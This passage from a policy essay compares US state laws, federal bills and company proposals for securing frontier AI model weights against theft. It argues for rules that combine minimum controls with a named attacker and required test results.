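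New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 called for protections against "sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended version requires companies to publish a framework but does not mandate any controls. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around published safety frameworks, which means most of these laws hold companies to their own commitments.

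No federal law yet sets security requirements for frontier weights, but Congress has several proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists members of both parties as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on July 23. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish how they secure nonpublic weights, to hire an independent auditor every year, and to justify any significant change to their frameworks within 30 days. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them at least once a year.

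The bill names no attackers and lists no controls. But it improves on California's reporting rule because it counts any unauthorized access to the weights as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Its sponsors have since split. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan as the least prescriptive of three current bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

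The other two bills would give the government more power. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws and promises that it will adapt as the technology changes (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the proposal's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.

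| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Does it prescribe controls? | Does it name attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use, voluntary | Yes, but companies may substitute others | Yes, though the company decides whether to include states |
| California SB 53 | In force | No, it requires disclosure and following one's own framework | No class of attacker |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No, much as in California | No class of attacker |
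| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed | Not in the bill, but a regulator would set minimum requirements for frameworks | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government would set safety standards | None in the published summaries |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | None in the published summaries, which focus on approval for release | None in the published summaries |

Two narrower bills deal with theft more directly. H.R. 3919, as introduced in the U.S. House, would direct the National Security Agency to write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft. Cybersecurity Dive describes another House bill that would direct the Government Accountability Office to audit the measures protecting model weights. The playbook could help companies choose defenses, and the audit could show whether those defenses work, but neither would by itself require a company to fix anything.

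Companies have also proposed rules for themselves. In its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to require a security program that is "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and robust against both outsiders and insiders. Developers would have to describe the program publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. They would also have to test their defenses regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and how much progress they had made in fixing them. Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill in October that would require a "robust security program", according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

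The June proposal is threat-based in spirit but does not specify how strong an attacker the company must stop. A threat-based rule is not enforceable without that standard, because a company and a regulator could disagree for years about whether a program is "robust". The proposal's most useful element is its requirement for test results, which would give the agency evidence as well as descriptions.

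The federal government already influences model releases without a published standard. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration's framework was still not public and that it was unclear which models it covered. The White House's SI Force has since given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. A secret standard may keep some information from attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether it is strict, whether it covers theft, or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

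### Designs that combine both

Based on the arguments above, a fixed list works well for basic controls, slow investments and anything a court has to judge, while naming an attacker works better for finding gaps and deciding what to fix first. ARI's August blueprint moves toward combining the two approaches by letting each developer write its own safety framework but holding all of them to minimum federal standards.

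A combined rule for a model that should withstand a crime syndicate might have these parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimum controls | A register of every copy of the weights, a second person's approval for access, and central logs |
| Named attacker | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or one employee with access to the weights |
| Required result | The smallest useful copy takes at least 30 days to leave |
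| Scheduled review | Every three months, and after any event that would reopen the threat model |
| Loosening | An outside body has to approve it first, while the company can tighten a requirement at any time |

This rule would catch both hypothetical developers. The one that sends crash reports would fail to meet its required result as soon as anyone pointed out the route, even with every minimum control in place. The one with 60 engineers would need outside approval to exclude them, and until then it would have to admit that it was missing its goal.

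Parts of existing rules are useful here. Since version 4.0, the payment card standard has let a company replace most listed controls with its own if it documents the risks and an assessor confirms that the substitutes achieve the stated purpose. This keeps the approval rule from blocking improvements, since replacing an old control with a better one can look like loosening. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on each plant at least every three years and leaves defense against foreign states to the government. AI developers change much faster than nuclear plants, so they would need far more frequent tests.

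The July FRONTIER text adds a requirement that independent organizations assessing the largest developers explain how their methods will keep pace with the technology. If new technology made those methods obsolete, the government would have to revoke the organization's license. The sponsors could apply the same idea to the list of controls, so that a control would lapse unless someone showed every two years that it still worked.

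The outside body is the hardest part to build. It needs people who understand attacks on AI systems, access to details that would help a thief, and enough independence to refuse a company it deals with every week. It also has to answer quickly. A reasonable design would give it ten working days to decide and let the company make emergency exceptions of up to 72 hours, provided it records them in writing. If the body is slow, engineers will use the emergency exception routinely, and the approval requirement will have very little effect.

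A combined rule must also specify what happens when nobody can meet the goal, as is now the case for protection against a top-priority state operation. Companies will press the outside body to name a weaker attacker if the only penalty is a halt, but without any penalty nothing enforces the goal. The July FRONTIER text would allow a model if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a sufficiently useful model could go ahead with weak protection.

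A better rule would let a company that can't yet stop the named attacker keep using the model, but only under conditions such as running fewer copies, isolating the network, and stating publicly which attackers could still succeed. These conditions would give the company a commercial reason to improve its security without tempting it to redefine the threat.
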